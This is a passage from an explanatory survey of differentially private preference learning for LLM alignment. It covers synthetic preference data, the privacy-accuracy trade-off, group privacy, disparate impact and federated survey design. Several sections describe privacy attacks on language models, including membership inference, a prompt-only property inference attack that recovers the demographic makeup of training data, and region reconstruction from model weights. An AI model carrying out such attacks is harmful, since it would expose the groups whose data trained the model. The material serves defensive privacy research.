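Methods that protect only the label add no noise to the prompt or either answer. Cho and Sun illustrate the danger with a chatbot user who mentions being a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. Randomizing which answer the user preferred would not stop a model from memorizing those details, and it would not hide that the conversation was in the training data.

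The text can even reveal the protected choice. A chat often continues from the reply the user picked, so if the developer stores the next turn, anyone who sees it can tell which reply the user chose, despite the randomized label.

DPPrefSyn, the method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis*, protects prompts, answers and labels together by replacing the whole dataset with an artificial one. It converts each prompt-answer pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's. One private procedure reduces each difference to 20 numbers, and another groups similar differences into five clusters. DP-SGD then trains a small reward model for each cluster. The clusters and their sizes are in effect a rough private estimate of how preferences vary, though they group comparisons rather than people.

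To build the new dataset, the software takes public prompts and has a language model write five answers to each. The software picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size, and uses that cluster's reward model to select the best and worst answers. The published steps do not include adding noise to the cluster sizes at this point, so anyone reusing the method should check that the sizes are private. A developer can then train any number of models on the artificial comparisons without increasing ε.

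On Anthropic's dataset at ε = 2, Pythia-2.8B trained on artificial data beat the dataset's preferred answers 56.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. It won 57.5% of the time when the artificial data was made without noise, and 38.7% when it was trained on the real data without privacy. The artificial data is unlikely to contain more information about raters' preferences than the real comparisons. Most of the gain came from better-written answers, since fine-tuning on the artificial preferred answers alone had already reached 55.2%.

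The choice of model to write the answers can reverse the result. In tests on another dataset, OpenAssistant, researchers trained Llama-3-8B at ε = 4. With DPPrefSyn, it won 60.3% of the time when a Qwen model wrote the answers but 42.3% when a Llama model wrote them. With DP-SGD on the real data, it won 45.8% of the time. DPPrefSyn still did better in further tests that gave all methods the same prompts or the same answer-writing model.

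The researchers also ran Feng and colleagues' membership test on OpenAssistant. When Qwen-3-4B was trained on the real data with DP-SGD at ε = 4, the test's area under the curve was 0.70, slightly below the 0.74 without differential privacy. With artificial data, the area was about 0.51, close to random guessing, but it was just as low when the method added no noise. Most of the resistance to this attack therefore came from keeping the real text out of the final training. The formal guarantee, which covers one record, still depends on the noise.

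### Is privacy free with enough data?

In the central model, the extra error from privacy shrinks faster than the ordinary error, so researchers sometimes conclude that privacy costs nothing once a dataset is large enough. Cho and Sun's bound on the language model's shortfall makes the condition clear. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where the first term is the ordinary error and the second is the cost of privacy. The second divided by the first is 1/(nε²), so the cost of privacy becomes negligible when n is much larger than 1/ε². With 10,000 comparisons, the ratio is 0.0001 at ε = 1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues' central method has a stricter condition, because n must also be large compared with the number of features. With 1,000 features, 10,000 comparisons might not be enough even at ε = 1.

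The claim doesn't hold for local noise. With randomized response at ε = 1, a developer needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as without noise, however large the dataset is. PrivDPO has the same limitation because its random pushes are equivalent to randomized response. More data reduces the total error, but privacy still accounts for most of it.

The claim can also fail when the guarantee covers a whole rater. Suppose N raters make m comparisons each. To guarantee ε for everything a rater contributed, a developer using a record-level method would have to give each comparison only ε/m. The total number of comparisons is Nm, so the two terms become

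d/(Nm) + d/(N²ε²)

The second term does not depend on the number of comparisons per rater. Asking the same people more questions reduces the ordinary error but not the error added by privacy, which therefore makes up a growing share of the total. Only recruiting more raters can reduce the privacy error. Even if InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had made millions of comparisons, this error would have been just as large.

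Zhang and colleagues' method does better, because the error from privacy and the ordinary error both shrink as raters make more comparisons. The ratio of the first to the second is √d/(ε√N), again leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 features, ε at 1 and 3,200 raters, about as many as in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, the ratio is 0.56. Privacy still adds substantial error in that case, and more comparisons per rater would not change the ratio. The bound also assumes that raters have similar preferences.

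If raters disagree, collecting more answers from the same people eventually stops reducing the ordinary error too, because a thousand answers from one person reveal little about anyone else. The accuracy of a private estimate of a population's values therefore depends on how many people took part, and for a small group, on how many of its members did.

### The methods compared

The studies measured accuracy differently and protected different things, so the accuracy losses below are not directly comparable. The theoretical results also depend on assumptions that real raters may not meet.

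| Method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response with corrected penalty (Chowdhury and colleagues) | One label, even from the collector | 1 | About 4.7 times as many comparisons needed (theory) |
| Random term in the total penalty (Chowdhury and colleagues) | One label | Any | Extra error proportional to 1/(nε) (theory) |
| Randomized response with a penalty for drifting (Wu and colleagues) | One label, even from the collector | 1 | Data worth 21% as much (theory) |
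| DP-SGD with direct preference optimization, as tested by *Private Direct Preference Optimization* | One record | 16 | Accuracy fell from 64% to 55% |
| AUP-RLHF (Zhang and colleagues) | All of a rater's choices | 3 and 8 | Won 39% and 63% of contests with the model before preference training |
| PrivDPO (*Private Direct Preference Optimization*) | One label | 0.5 and 1 | 5.1 to 5.6 points of accuracy at 0.5, and 1.2 to 2.7 points at 1 |
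| Private reward model (Cho and Sun) | One record | 1 | 43% of the possible improvement, including ordinary error (simulation) |
| PrivBoN (Jain and colleagues) | One person's data, for each reply | 0.8 | None in the worked example (theory) |
| DPPrefSyn (*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis*) | One record | 2 | Win rate fell from 57.5% to 56.5% |

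## What can be learned about a minority group, and whether noise hides it

The methods described so far protect one label, one record or all of one rater's data. Even when they work perfectly, someone can still learn a fact about a group as a whole, which is called group inference.

Suppose a religious community of 1,000 adults officially opposes assisted dying. All of them compare answers for a developer, and 400 prefer the answer based on the patient's right to choose. If the developer publishes only that total, nobody can tell who the 400 are. But the community's leaders learn that four in ten members disagree with them, and may start questioning people. A campaign could aim its advertising at the community. A stranger who meets a member can assume a 40% chance that this person would pick the right-to-choose answer. Linking each person's choices together would reveal more, but even unlinked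 choices put upper and lower limits on the size of each camp.

### Harm to people nobody has identified

*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) describes harms to people because of a group they belonged to. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers chose their victims by perceived ethnicity. In Egypt in 2011, phone companies had to send their subscribers messages meant to frighten protesters. In Kenya in 2012, intruders obtained records from the mobile-money service M-Pesa and used them to fake support for new political parties, for which they needed large numbers of people but no one in particular.

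Not all of these cases involved data analysis, but they show that someone who wants to harm a group may not need any names. Data can make the group easier to find. An Indonesian phone company told a United Nations official that it could work out customers' religion from how they used their phones. Taylor and colleagues also describe how a government could one day track a cluster of migrants' phones across the Mediterranean and use their route and country of origin to decide whether to rescue them.

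The same kind of knowledge can also help people. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used phone records to find where people leaving the capital had gone, so that aid workers could direct cholera prevention there. A developer who knows that 40% of a religious community disagrees with its leaders can stop a chatbot from treating the leaders' position as the view of every member.

### Does a group have privacy of its own?

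In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that protecting each member's identity does not protect the group. He says that people who analyze large datasets are usually interested in types of people, such as dog owners or those who attend a certain mosque, rather than in any one person. He therefore proposes a right to privacy that belongs to the group itself, much as the right of self-determination belongs to a nation and not to each citizen separately.

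Taylor and colleagues argue that sorting people into a group can itself infringe the group's privacy, even if the members never find out. They are responding to the objection that groups are too fluid to hold rights, so a group's privacy could be no more than the sum of its members' privacy. The passengers on a bus, for example, are a different group after every stop, and only the individuals stay the same. Taylor and colleagues reply that this gets the order wrong, because an analyst first picks a property, such as being Muslim or being retired, and that choice creates the group. *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics* (Mittelstadt, 2017) likewise argues that people grouped by an algorithm share an interest in what others learn about the group and do with that knowledge.

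The reply explains how groups form, but it doesn't show that every such group can hold a right. People who happen to choose similar chatbot answers don't know about one another, so they can't discuss what to keep secret or appoint someone to speak for them, as a family or a congregation can. A strict right against group inference would also let current smokers veto research on smoking and cancer.

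Floridi's practical point holds whether we say the loss belongs to the religious community or to its individual members. The published total can harm those members even if their names are hidden.

### Why differential privacy lets facts about large groups through

The limit for a group is calculated in the same way as the limit for the nurse's 50 answers, except that the units now belong to different people. In general, a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes a guarantee of k times ε for a group of k units (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026, *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*).

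Suppose the developer publishes the community's total at ε = 0.1, and everyone already knows how many members took part. One person's choice can change the total by at most 1. The standard method, which Watson explains, adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, or 10. The standard deviation of this noise is √2 times the scale, or about 14. The published total would usually fall between about 386 and 414, so the leaders would still learn that roughly 40% of members dissent.

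If the developer also publishes a total for the community's five doctors, noise of 14 almost completely hides the true figure, which can only be between 0 and 5. Someone who thought it equally likely that all five or none of them picked the answer could become at most 62% sure of either after seeing the published total.

| People in the group | ε for the whole group | Odds can grow at most | Typical error in the group's published share |
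|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 283 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 times | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | more than 10⁴³ times | 1.4 points |

The doctors' protection also weakens as the developer publishes more. If it released totals for 100 similar questions, each with fresh noise and its own ε of 0.1, the noise in the average total would shrink to 1.4, small enough to reveal five doctors who always picked the same kind of answer.

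Differential privacy is not designed to protect facts about a whole population (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020, *Attribute Privacy*), so none of this is a flaw in the mathematics. A developer who wants to hide what 1,000 people think needs a different method.

### Recovering proportions from a trained model

A developer that publishes no totals may still reveal them through a model. Property inference means estimating the proportion of a model's training data that has some property. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* They fine-tuned language models on sets of 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which women were 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients, and then tried to recover the percentage from the models.

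The simplest attack needs only the ability to send prompts. The attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question," and lets it continue. After collecting 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts, the attacker has another model label the patient in each one as male or female, then calculates the share of each. For Llama 3 models trained on whole conversations, this estimate was off by about 1 percentage point on average, and 500 continuations brought the error below 2 points.

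The attack worked much worse on models trained to produce only the doctor's reply, because patients mostly reveal their gender in their own messages. For Llama 3 trained this way, the average error was about 14 percentage points, no better than always guessing 50%. A more demanding attack reduced the error to about 9 points. It requires the attacker to fine-tune dozens of models on similar conversations with known percentages of women, record how often each model uses words such as "her" and "ovaries," and learn to predict the percentage from those frequencies.

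Huang and colleagues did not test preference data, and they leave the distribution of opinions in a dataset to future work. Their results suggest that the risk depends on what the model learns to imitate. The output of a model trained on chatbot users' prompts as well as the replies may reveal who those users are. A reward model trained on people's choices doesn't write patients' messages, but its scores may reveal which answers a group prefers, because it is trained to learn those preferences.

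The follow-up paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), describes a defense meant to hide the true proportion of women by changing the finished model. The developer picks a target, in this case 50% women, and checks the gender of the patients in the model's continuations. If there are too few women, further training favors continuations with women, and if there are too many, continuations with men. One version uses direct preference optimization, with artificial comparisons in place of human ones.

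For models trained on whole conversations, the defense raised the simple attack's average error from 3.5 points to 17.4 with direct preference optimization and 13.6 with a reinforcement learning method. Always guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points. The quality of the medical answers barely changed. But the attack based on word frequencies was still off by only 7 to 8 points. The defense had changed how many women appeared in the output but left some traces of the original data in the model's choice of words.

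### A study of survey answers

One experiment comes close to the problem of hiding a group's values. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality. Respondents choose points on a scale rather than comparing answers.

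Qi and colleagues began by demonstrating an attack on a language model they had fine-tuned on the average answers from different regions. The attacker had the model's weights but not its training data, and tried to reconstruct each region's pattern of answers and work out which region a given record came from. They report that the attacker had a high probability of telling the regions apart.

They then tested three ways of adding noise. For each of 94 survey questions, they combined a group's answers into one label, usually the median, and had a language model write 20 versions of the question. This produced 1,500 training examples from 75 questions and 380 test examples from the other 19. The models had to predict the label.

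Randomized response sometimes replaces the finished label with another answer. With four possible answers and ε = 1, it keeps the label 48% of the time and picks each of the others 17% of the time. The exponential mechanism draws a label at random instead of taking the median, strongly favoring popular answers. At ε = 1, an answer with ten more supporters than another is 148 times as likely to be drawn. The third method, DP-SGD, adds noise during training without changing the labels.

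The table shows the best result for each method with Qwen3.5-9B. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true labels, as a fraction of the scale's length.

| Method | Lowest error | ε at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 512.8 |

Compared with training without privacy, the error was 41% higher with the exponential mechanism and 58% higher with DP-SGD. (The paper reports 45% and 63% because it uses the randomized-response result as the baseline.) The error was slightly lower with randomized response, probably because of chance differences between training runs. The noise can't have caused the improvement, because at ε = 16 the chance that it changes a given four-option label is about 1 in 3 million, and in most runs all 1,500 labels would stay the same.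 An ε of 16 also allows an observer's odds on a guess about someone's data to grow almost 9 million times.

The study is more informative at lower values of ε. The researchers tested these on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They trained the model on sampled answers instead of medians, and measured how closely its answers matched the human distribution using total variation, the share of the model's probability that would have to move from one answer to another for the two distributions to match.

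| Training | Similarity (higher is closer) | Total variation (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.372 |
| No privacy | 0.843 | 0.182 |
| Randomized response, ε = 1 | 0.748 | 0.293 |
| Randomized response, ε = 5 | 0.836 | 0.189 |
| Randomized response, ε = 10 | 0.846 | 0.178 |
| Randomized response, ε = 20 | 0.843 | 0.182 |

The model kept 42% of the benefit of training at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 5, as measured by total variation. The exponential mechanism also did better than DP-SGD on this test. Qi and colleagues note that strong privacy kept the model's answers more varied, while models trained with a large ε put too much probability on the most popular answer. But randomized response pushes any distribution toward an even split, so some of that variety may come from the added noise.

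It's hard to say whom these methods protect. In the main experiment, randomized response protects a single label, which already combines many people's answers. At a small ε, this could hide a group's median answer to one question, which ordinary protection for individuals would not do. However, each question appears in the training data 20 times. The paper's estimate of how many labels change treats all 1,500 labels as separate. If the software also randomizes each copy separately, the true answer will stand out, because at ε = 1 it would appear in about 9 or 10 of the 20 copies and each wrong answer in 3 or 4. For a respondent who answered all 75 training questions, the guarantee at ε = 1 would be no stronger than ε = 75.

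Using the median also removes minority answers before any noise is added. If 60% of a region gives the lowest answer and 40% the highest, the label is the lowest answer, so the model learns nothing about the 40%.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack identifies regions, not respondents. They also don't report repeating it on the models trained with noise. The study therefore shows that a model can expose a region's pattern of answers, but it doesn't show that any of the three methods would prevent this.

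### Definitions that protect facts about a group

In a dataset with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, differential privacy limits how much the results can change when one row changes. Zhang and colleagues wanted a similar guarantee for a whole column, such as everyone's income or view on assisted dying. They call this attribute privacy and distinguish two versions. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the people in the data, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if the national rate is public. Distributional attribute privacy hides a fact about the wider population from which the data came. For the religious community, the first would hide what these 1,000 members think, and the second would hide what followers of the faith think in general.

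Both versions build on Pufferfish, a more general framework in which the data holder has to specify three things:

- the possible secrets, such as "400 members dissent" and "500 members dissent"
- which pairs of secrets an observer must not be able to tell apart
- the assumptions an observer might make about how the data arose.

For every such pair and assumption, any output must be at most e^ε times as likely under one secret as under the other. Seeing the output can then multiply the observer's odds between the two secrets by at most e^ε. Unlike the limit in ordinary differential privacy, this one also covers what the observer learns from everyone else's data.

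The amount of noise needed depends on how closely the published result is related to the secret. A count of members who prefer a certain soup recipe might need hardly any noise to protect their views on assisted dying. A count of members who support abortion rights would need much more, because views on the two issues tend to go together. For the same reason, deleting the sensitive column isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues designed practical methods for when the data holder can describe these relationships, for example with a bell curve in several dimensions, but the privacy guarantee may fail if the description is wrong.

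Pufferfish can also fail completely when it is used twice. In an example adapted from Bai and colleagues, the secret is whether most members of the community favor answer A or answer B. The developer publishes two full datasets, first one with a majority for A, then one with a majority for B. One is real, and the other is a random fake drawn from the distribution that observers already assume. After one release, an observer learns nothing about which majority is real, so the measured leak is zero. But if the developer repeats the process with a new fake, the real dataset will almost certainly be the only one that appears both times, and the observer then has every member's record.

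Bai and colleagues proved that a Pufferfish method must also satisfy conditions like those of differential privacy to prevent this and make its privacy budgets add up reliably. They recommend starting from existing differentially private methods and adjusting ε to suit the secret.

For the community's total, the adjustment shows how much noise it would take to hide a group's views. Hiding the difference between 400 and 500 dissenters at ε = 1 takes noise with a scale of 100 and a standard deviation of about 141, or 14 percentage points. Hiding every possible total from 0 to 1,000 at the same ε takes noise with a standard deviation of about 1,414. That is more than the community's population, so the published figure would be nearly worthless.

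### Hiding a group or representing it

The GlobalOpinionQA results measure how useful the model is, but they can also be read as a measure of how much it reveals about a population's opinions. When the model's answers closely match the human distribution, anyone who can see its word probabilities, or ask it the same question many times, can estimate how opinion is divided. If a group wanted to keep its opinions private, a model that kept 96% of the benefit of training at ε = 5 would fail to protect it. Improving the noise cannot change this, because a developer needs the information the group wants to hide in order to represent the group.

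Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about other kinds of data, since the confidential facts are often unrelated to a model's job. A customer-service model doesn't need to reveal that most customers have low incomes. A developer of preference models could similarly hide how many raters came from one clinic, or what they earned, and still represent their views, but this doesn't help when the views themselves are confidential.

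Steering a model toward a false proportion would hide the views by misreporting them. If the developer made the model's answers match national opinion on assisted dying, nobody could infer the community's dissent from them, but the community would also lose the representation that pluralistic alignment is supposed to provide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their defense could conceal facts that should be public, such as demographic bias in training data. Attribute privacy has a related limitation. Zhang and colleagues say it would not suit policies such as affirmative action, which must consider a protected attribute.

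Developers can still reduce the exposure by revealing less about who holds which view. A chatbot that explains the main positions on assisted dying presents the dissenters' view without disclosing that 40% of one community shares it. A model that imitates a named community, expressing each view as often as its members hold it, discloses much more. The developer could also publish estimates only for large regions and keep those for small communities private, although the communities would then have to trust the developer.

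Members may disagree about whether the total should be published. The 400 dissenters might want it published to show that they are not alone, while the leaders want it kept secret. If the right to privacy belongs to the community as a whole, the leaders will probably exercise it.

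## What protection costs in accuracy, and who pays

A developer can estimate the average view on assisted dying from quite noisy answers. Estimating the value distribution is much harder because it requires multiplying several answers from the same rater, which also multiplies their noise.

### Why the average survives noise better than the distribution

In the running example, 10% of raters pick answer A with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.2. Suppose each rater answers three times, and the rater's device applies randomized response at ε = 1 to each answer, so that 73.1% of reports match the rater's actual answer.

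To undo the flips on average, the developer counts each report of A as 1.58 and each report of B as −0.58. This corrected value averages 1 if the true choice was A (0.731 × 1.58 − 0.269 × 0.58) and 0 if it was B. The correction removes the bias but spreads the values out. The square of the corrected value averages 1.92 for a true A and 0.92 for a true B, compared with 1 and 0 for the true choices.

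For a rater who picks A with probability p, the average square is therefore p + 0.92. To estimate the kth moment, the developer multiplies k of that rater's corrected values, and the average square of the product is (p + 0.92)ᵏ. Averaging over raters and subtracting the square of the moment gives the variance. For the second moment, that is

0.1 × 1.82² + 0.9 × 1.12² − 0.117² ≈ 1.45

With the true answers, the product is 1 if every choice was A and 0 otherwise, so its variance is m(1 − m), where m is the moment.

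| Moment | Value | Variance with true answers | Variance with randomized answers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.27 | 0.197 | 1.118 | 5.7 times |
| Second | 0.117 | 0.103 | 1.448 | 14.0 times |
| Third | 0.0801 | 0.074 | 1.864 | 25.3 times |

Solving for the two types amplifies these errors. With all three reports from each of 10,000 raters, the estimated average is 27%, give or take 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points without noise. The estimated size of the minority is 10%, give or take roughly 7.5 points, compared with 0.7 points without noise. The developer would need about 1.1 million raters to estimate the minority's size as precisely as 10,000 raters would allow without noise.

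Each rater in this example also gets a guarantee of only ε = 3. Splitting a total of ε = 1 across the three answers would multiply the variance of the third moment by about 10,500.

Much of this loss comes from randomizing each answer separately. The device could instead count how many times the rater picked A, from 0 to 3, and randomize only that count. At ε = 3 it would send the true count 87% of the time, and the error in the minority's size would be about 0.9 points. Even at ε = 1 for the whole rater, the error would be 2.7 points, compared with 7.5 points from separate randomization at a total of ε = 3. This method works poorly across many different questions, because the device then has to randomize a whole pattern of answers. With ten yes/no questions at ε = 3, it could send the true pattern only 2% of the time.

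With a trusted collector, the loss of accuracy is even smaller. Adding noise to the four totals at ε = 1 would change the estimated size of the minority by about 0.05 points, far less than the ordinary sampling error.

*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates that the noise needed to protect a list of m answers grows with m² if raters score each answer, but only with m if they rank the answers.

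### Why small groups lose more

Private training can also spread errors unevenly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) provided the best-known early evidence in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, it still recognized 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

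Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with clipping alone or noise alone, so most of the damage came from combining them. A model usually does worse on examples of a kind it has rarely seen, which gives them large gradients, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so noise could easily outweigh their remaining influence after clipping.

The same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose 10% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Without privacy protection, training settles when the model gives A a probability of 10%. At that point, each minority choice pushes the model toward A with a strength of 0.9 and each majority choice pushes it toward B with a strength of 0.1, so the two sides balance (10% × 0.9 = 90% × 0.1). If clipping limits every push to 0.25, they balance when 10% × 0.25 equals 90% × the model's probability for A.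 That probability is 2.8%, so clipping alone removes nearly three-quarters of the minority's support. A limit of 0.9 or more would avoid this, but the noise would have to grow in proportion to the limit to keep the same privacy.

The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. A developer's stated ε caps everyone's privacy loss, but an example that hardly affects training has a smaller individual ε. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) found that groups with lower accuracy generally had higher individual ε values. In one test on photographs of faces, the average ε was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest accuracy.

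People with the most sensitive data might reasonably ask for stronger protection than everyone else. *INO-SGD* (2026) studies systems that allow this and the imbalance in accuracy that can result. For example, if the developer adds more noise to data from people with a stigmatized illness, the model learns less about them.

### What later research changed

Several studies confirmed that private training can widen accuracy gaps between groups, but group size only partly explains this. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 points for a rare one. On two datasets about people, however, the smaller group did not always lose more. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) divided the same photographs into small groups in two ways,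 with similar group sizes each time. Private training sharply reduced accuracy for only one of the two sets of groups.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) offer a theory of why privacy protection reduces accuracy more for some groups than others. In their simplified neural network, a group's error from privacy depends on its share of the data, how severely clipping affects it, and how strong its distinctive features are compared with the noise. A small group with an obvious pattern may have less error than a larger one with a subtle pattern.

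Researchers also disagree about how much of the damage is avoidable. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested a claim by de Oliveira and colleagues that this damage arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Private training widened the accuracy gap between groups or classes on four of six datasets. Choosing settings for private training improved overall accuracy on all six, but it narrowed the gap on only two of those four and removed the added gap on one. Trying many settings on the same private data also leaks some information, which the stated ε may not account for. A modified clipping method that scales all gradients together helped in some cases, but not reliably.

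The strongest contrary evidence comes from medical images. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on public photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. On one dataset, its area under the curve was 89.2% at ε = 8 and 90.0% without privacy. On a second dataset, the gaps between age, sex and race groups were not systematically larger than in the non-private model. So private training need not widen gaps, at least with hundreds of thousands of examples, a good starting model and a fairly weak guarantee. Xu and Chen warn that a public starting model helps less when the private data have different features, which might be true of a minority's moral views.

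A smaller gap between groups can also mean that everyone is worse off. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) found that models for detecting toxic comments scored better on one fairness measure as privacy became stricter, mainly because they missed more toxic comments about most groups.

None of these results comes from preference data, and there appears to be no published test of how private training changes a model's accuracy for different groups of raters. Qi and colleagues come closest with their survey experiments, but they do not report accuracy by region. The clipping example gives a reason to expect accuracy to fall more for some groups than others, as does Zhang and colleagues' method for protecting whole raters, which can drop a minority's feedback entirely. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) gives another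 reason. It proves a limit on how much privacy can reduce fairness, but the limit is looser when the model is less confident about each group, and a preference model should be least confident on contested moral questions.

### Do privacy, accuracy and fairness conflict?

Some theorists argue that privacy, fairness and accuracy are incompatible. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, studied a fairness rule called equal opportunity. For a preference model, this could mean that among people who would pick A, the model predicts A equally often for the minority and the majority. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), they found that no classifier can satisfy both this rule and ε-differential privacy and still be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

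Privacy and fairness conflict when fairness must be certain. Under ε-differential privacy, changing one record can make a possible model less likely, but never impossible. Any model that could come from one dataset could therefore come from every other dataset of the same size. If every possible model must be fair, each must be fair for every population, not just the one that supplied the data. A model that gives everyone the same answer meets this requirement, but a useful model will be unfair for some population.

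Both requirements are stricter than most developers need. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) presents two algorithms that combine a similar fairness rule with the weaker form of differential privacy that includes δ. The trade-offs are milder if the model may use people's group membership when it makes predictions, although that requires collecting another sensitive fact. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) constructs populations in which exact equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy even without a privacy requirement.

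Sanyal and colleagues proved that privacy can conflict with accuracy on small subgroups, even under the weaker form of differential privacy. In some datasets with a few large subgroups and very many tiny ones, a private model can be wrong at most 2.5% of the time overall, while its error rate on the tiny subgroups is at least 50 percentage points higher. The model has to learn each subgroup's answer from that subgroup's own records, but privacy stops it from relying on just one or two of them. Very strict privacy would narrow the gap only by making the model inaccurate on the large subgroups too.

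This result depends on one subgroup's answers revealing nothing about another's. Values are often predictable across subgroups, since people in different towns or religions may belong to the same rater type. The theorem poorly describes 200 like-minded people in a survey of 10,000. It fits better if a developer divides those people by region, religion and age until some combinations contain only one person.

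### Choices when designing a value survey

Much of the cost depends on decisions the developer makes before adding any noise.

| Choice | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each person fewer questions | Leaves fewer answers to combine into a profile | Detail about the distribution, since t answers reveal only t moments |
| Delete the links between answers | Stops one known answer from leading to the others | Usually everything except averages |
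| Repeat questions only for a small subsample | Keeps most people's answers unlinked | Precision about rare types |
| Publish results only for groups above a minimum size | Hides small groups from readers | Information those groups may want known |
| Shuffle reports before the collector sees them | Hides who sent each report | Requires an intermediary that raters trust |
| Keep data on users' devices | Keeps raw choices from the collector | Guarantees nothing about the trained model |
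| Choose each question adaptively | Reduces the number of answers needed | Makes each answer more revealing |

A subsample can provide more protection than its size suggests. If the developer picks one person in five at random and keeps the selection secret, outsiders don't know whose records the results depend on. A guarantee of ε = 1 for the subsample's results then becomes about 0.3 for everyone who might have been in it. This added protection doesn't hold against the collector, who knows who was selected.

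Minimum group sizes give no such guarantee. If the threshold is 50 people, a group's appearance in the results reveals that it has at least 50 members, which could confirm that a particular person took part. Readers may also be able to work out a hidden group's results by subtracting the published groups from the national total. The developer should also add noise and check which totals readers could combine.

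Shuffling works best when devices also add noise. Suppose 10,000 devices each send one yes/no answer at ε = 3, which flips about 4.7% of the answers. If an intermediary removes the senders' identities and mixes the reports, the collector effectively learns only the total. The flips give that total a standard deviation of about 21 people, while one person's choice shifts it by at most 1. This protection is much stronger than ε = 3, but it drops back to ε = 3 if the intermediary secretly shares the senders' identities. Shuffling each answer separately would also destroy the links between a person's answers, so a developer who wants the distribution should have devices send one tally per person.

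### Keeping preference data on devices

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them and returns the updated model for another round. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used this approach to predict how groups would answer opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. It reports alignment scores about 4% higher than with centralized training, and almost the same fairness between groups.

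Their system does not use differential privacy, and they acknowledge that attackers may be able to infer sensitive information from the parameters that participants share. Cryptography can hide each participant's changes by revealing only the total, but the finished model still depends on everyone's data, so anyone who can query it can try the membership and property inference attacks described earlier.

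Federated systems for preferences may also treat a whole group, such as a country, as one participant, as *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) does. The server sends out candidate answers, and each group returns a score for every answer. The raw data stay with the group, but the design does nothing to prevent the server from inferring the group's preferences from its scores. For fairness, the server uses each group's scores to give more weight to groups that the model has served badly. This improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with simple averaging. If a group's scores were too noisy, the server could not measure how well the model was serving that group.

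Adding noise to federated training brings back unequal accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. With clipping and noise, the model relied more on the most popular words. It was less accurate than a model trained without either for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, but more accurate for those with extremely small vocabularies.

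### Asking the most revealing questions

Adaptive questioning reduces the number of answers a developer needs, but that number can be a misleading measure of exposure. In the running example, each choice of A multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the minority by 4.5, so three choices multiply them by about 91. If the minority picked A with probability 0.6 and the majority with probability 0.4, each choice would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the same increase would take about 11 choices. A system that selects the most informative questions will pick the first kind.

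The choice of the next question can reveal a rater's earlier answer. Suppose the device randomizes a rater's reply about assisted dying but uses the true reply to choose the next question. A collector who sees that question may be able to work out the true reply. The system should therefore choose questions using only the randomized reports, so that the questions reveal nothing more than the reports do.

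A developer can also choose whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI models to predict everyone's choices, then collects a limited number of human answers where those predictions seem most likely to be wrong. The system selects the whole batch of questions in advance, so it does not react to a person's earlier answers. It can give priority to people whom the AI predicts badly or to a group that the developer specifies. In tests with simulated people, collecting their answers to 20% of the comparisons recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost by relying on AI predictions alone.

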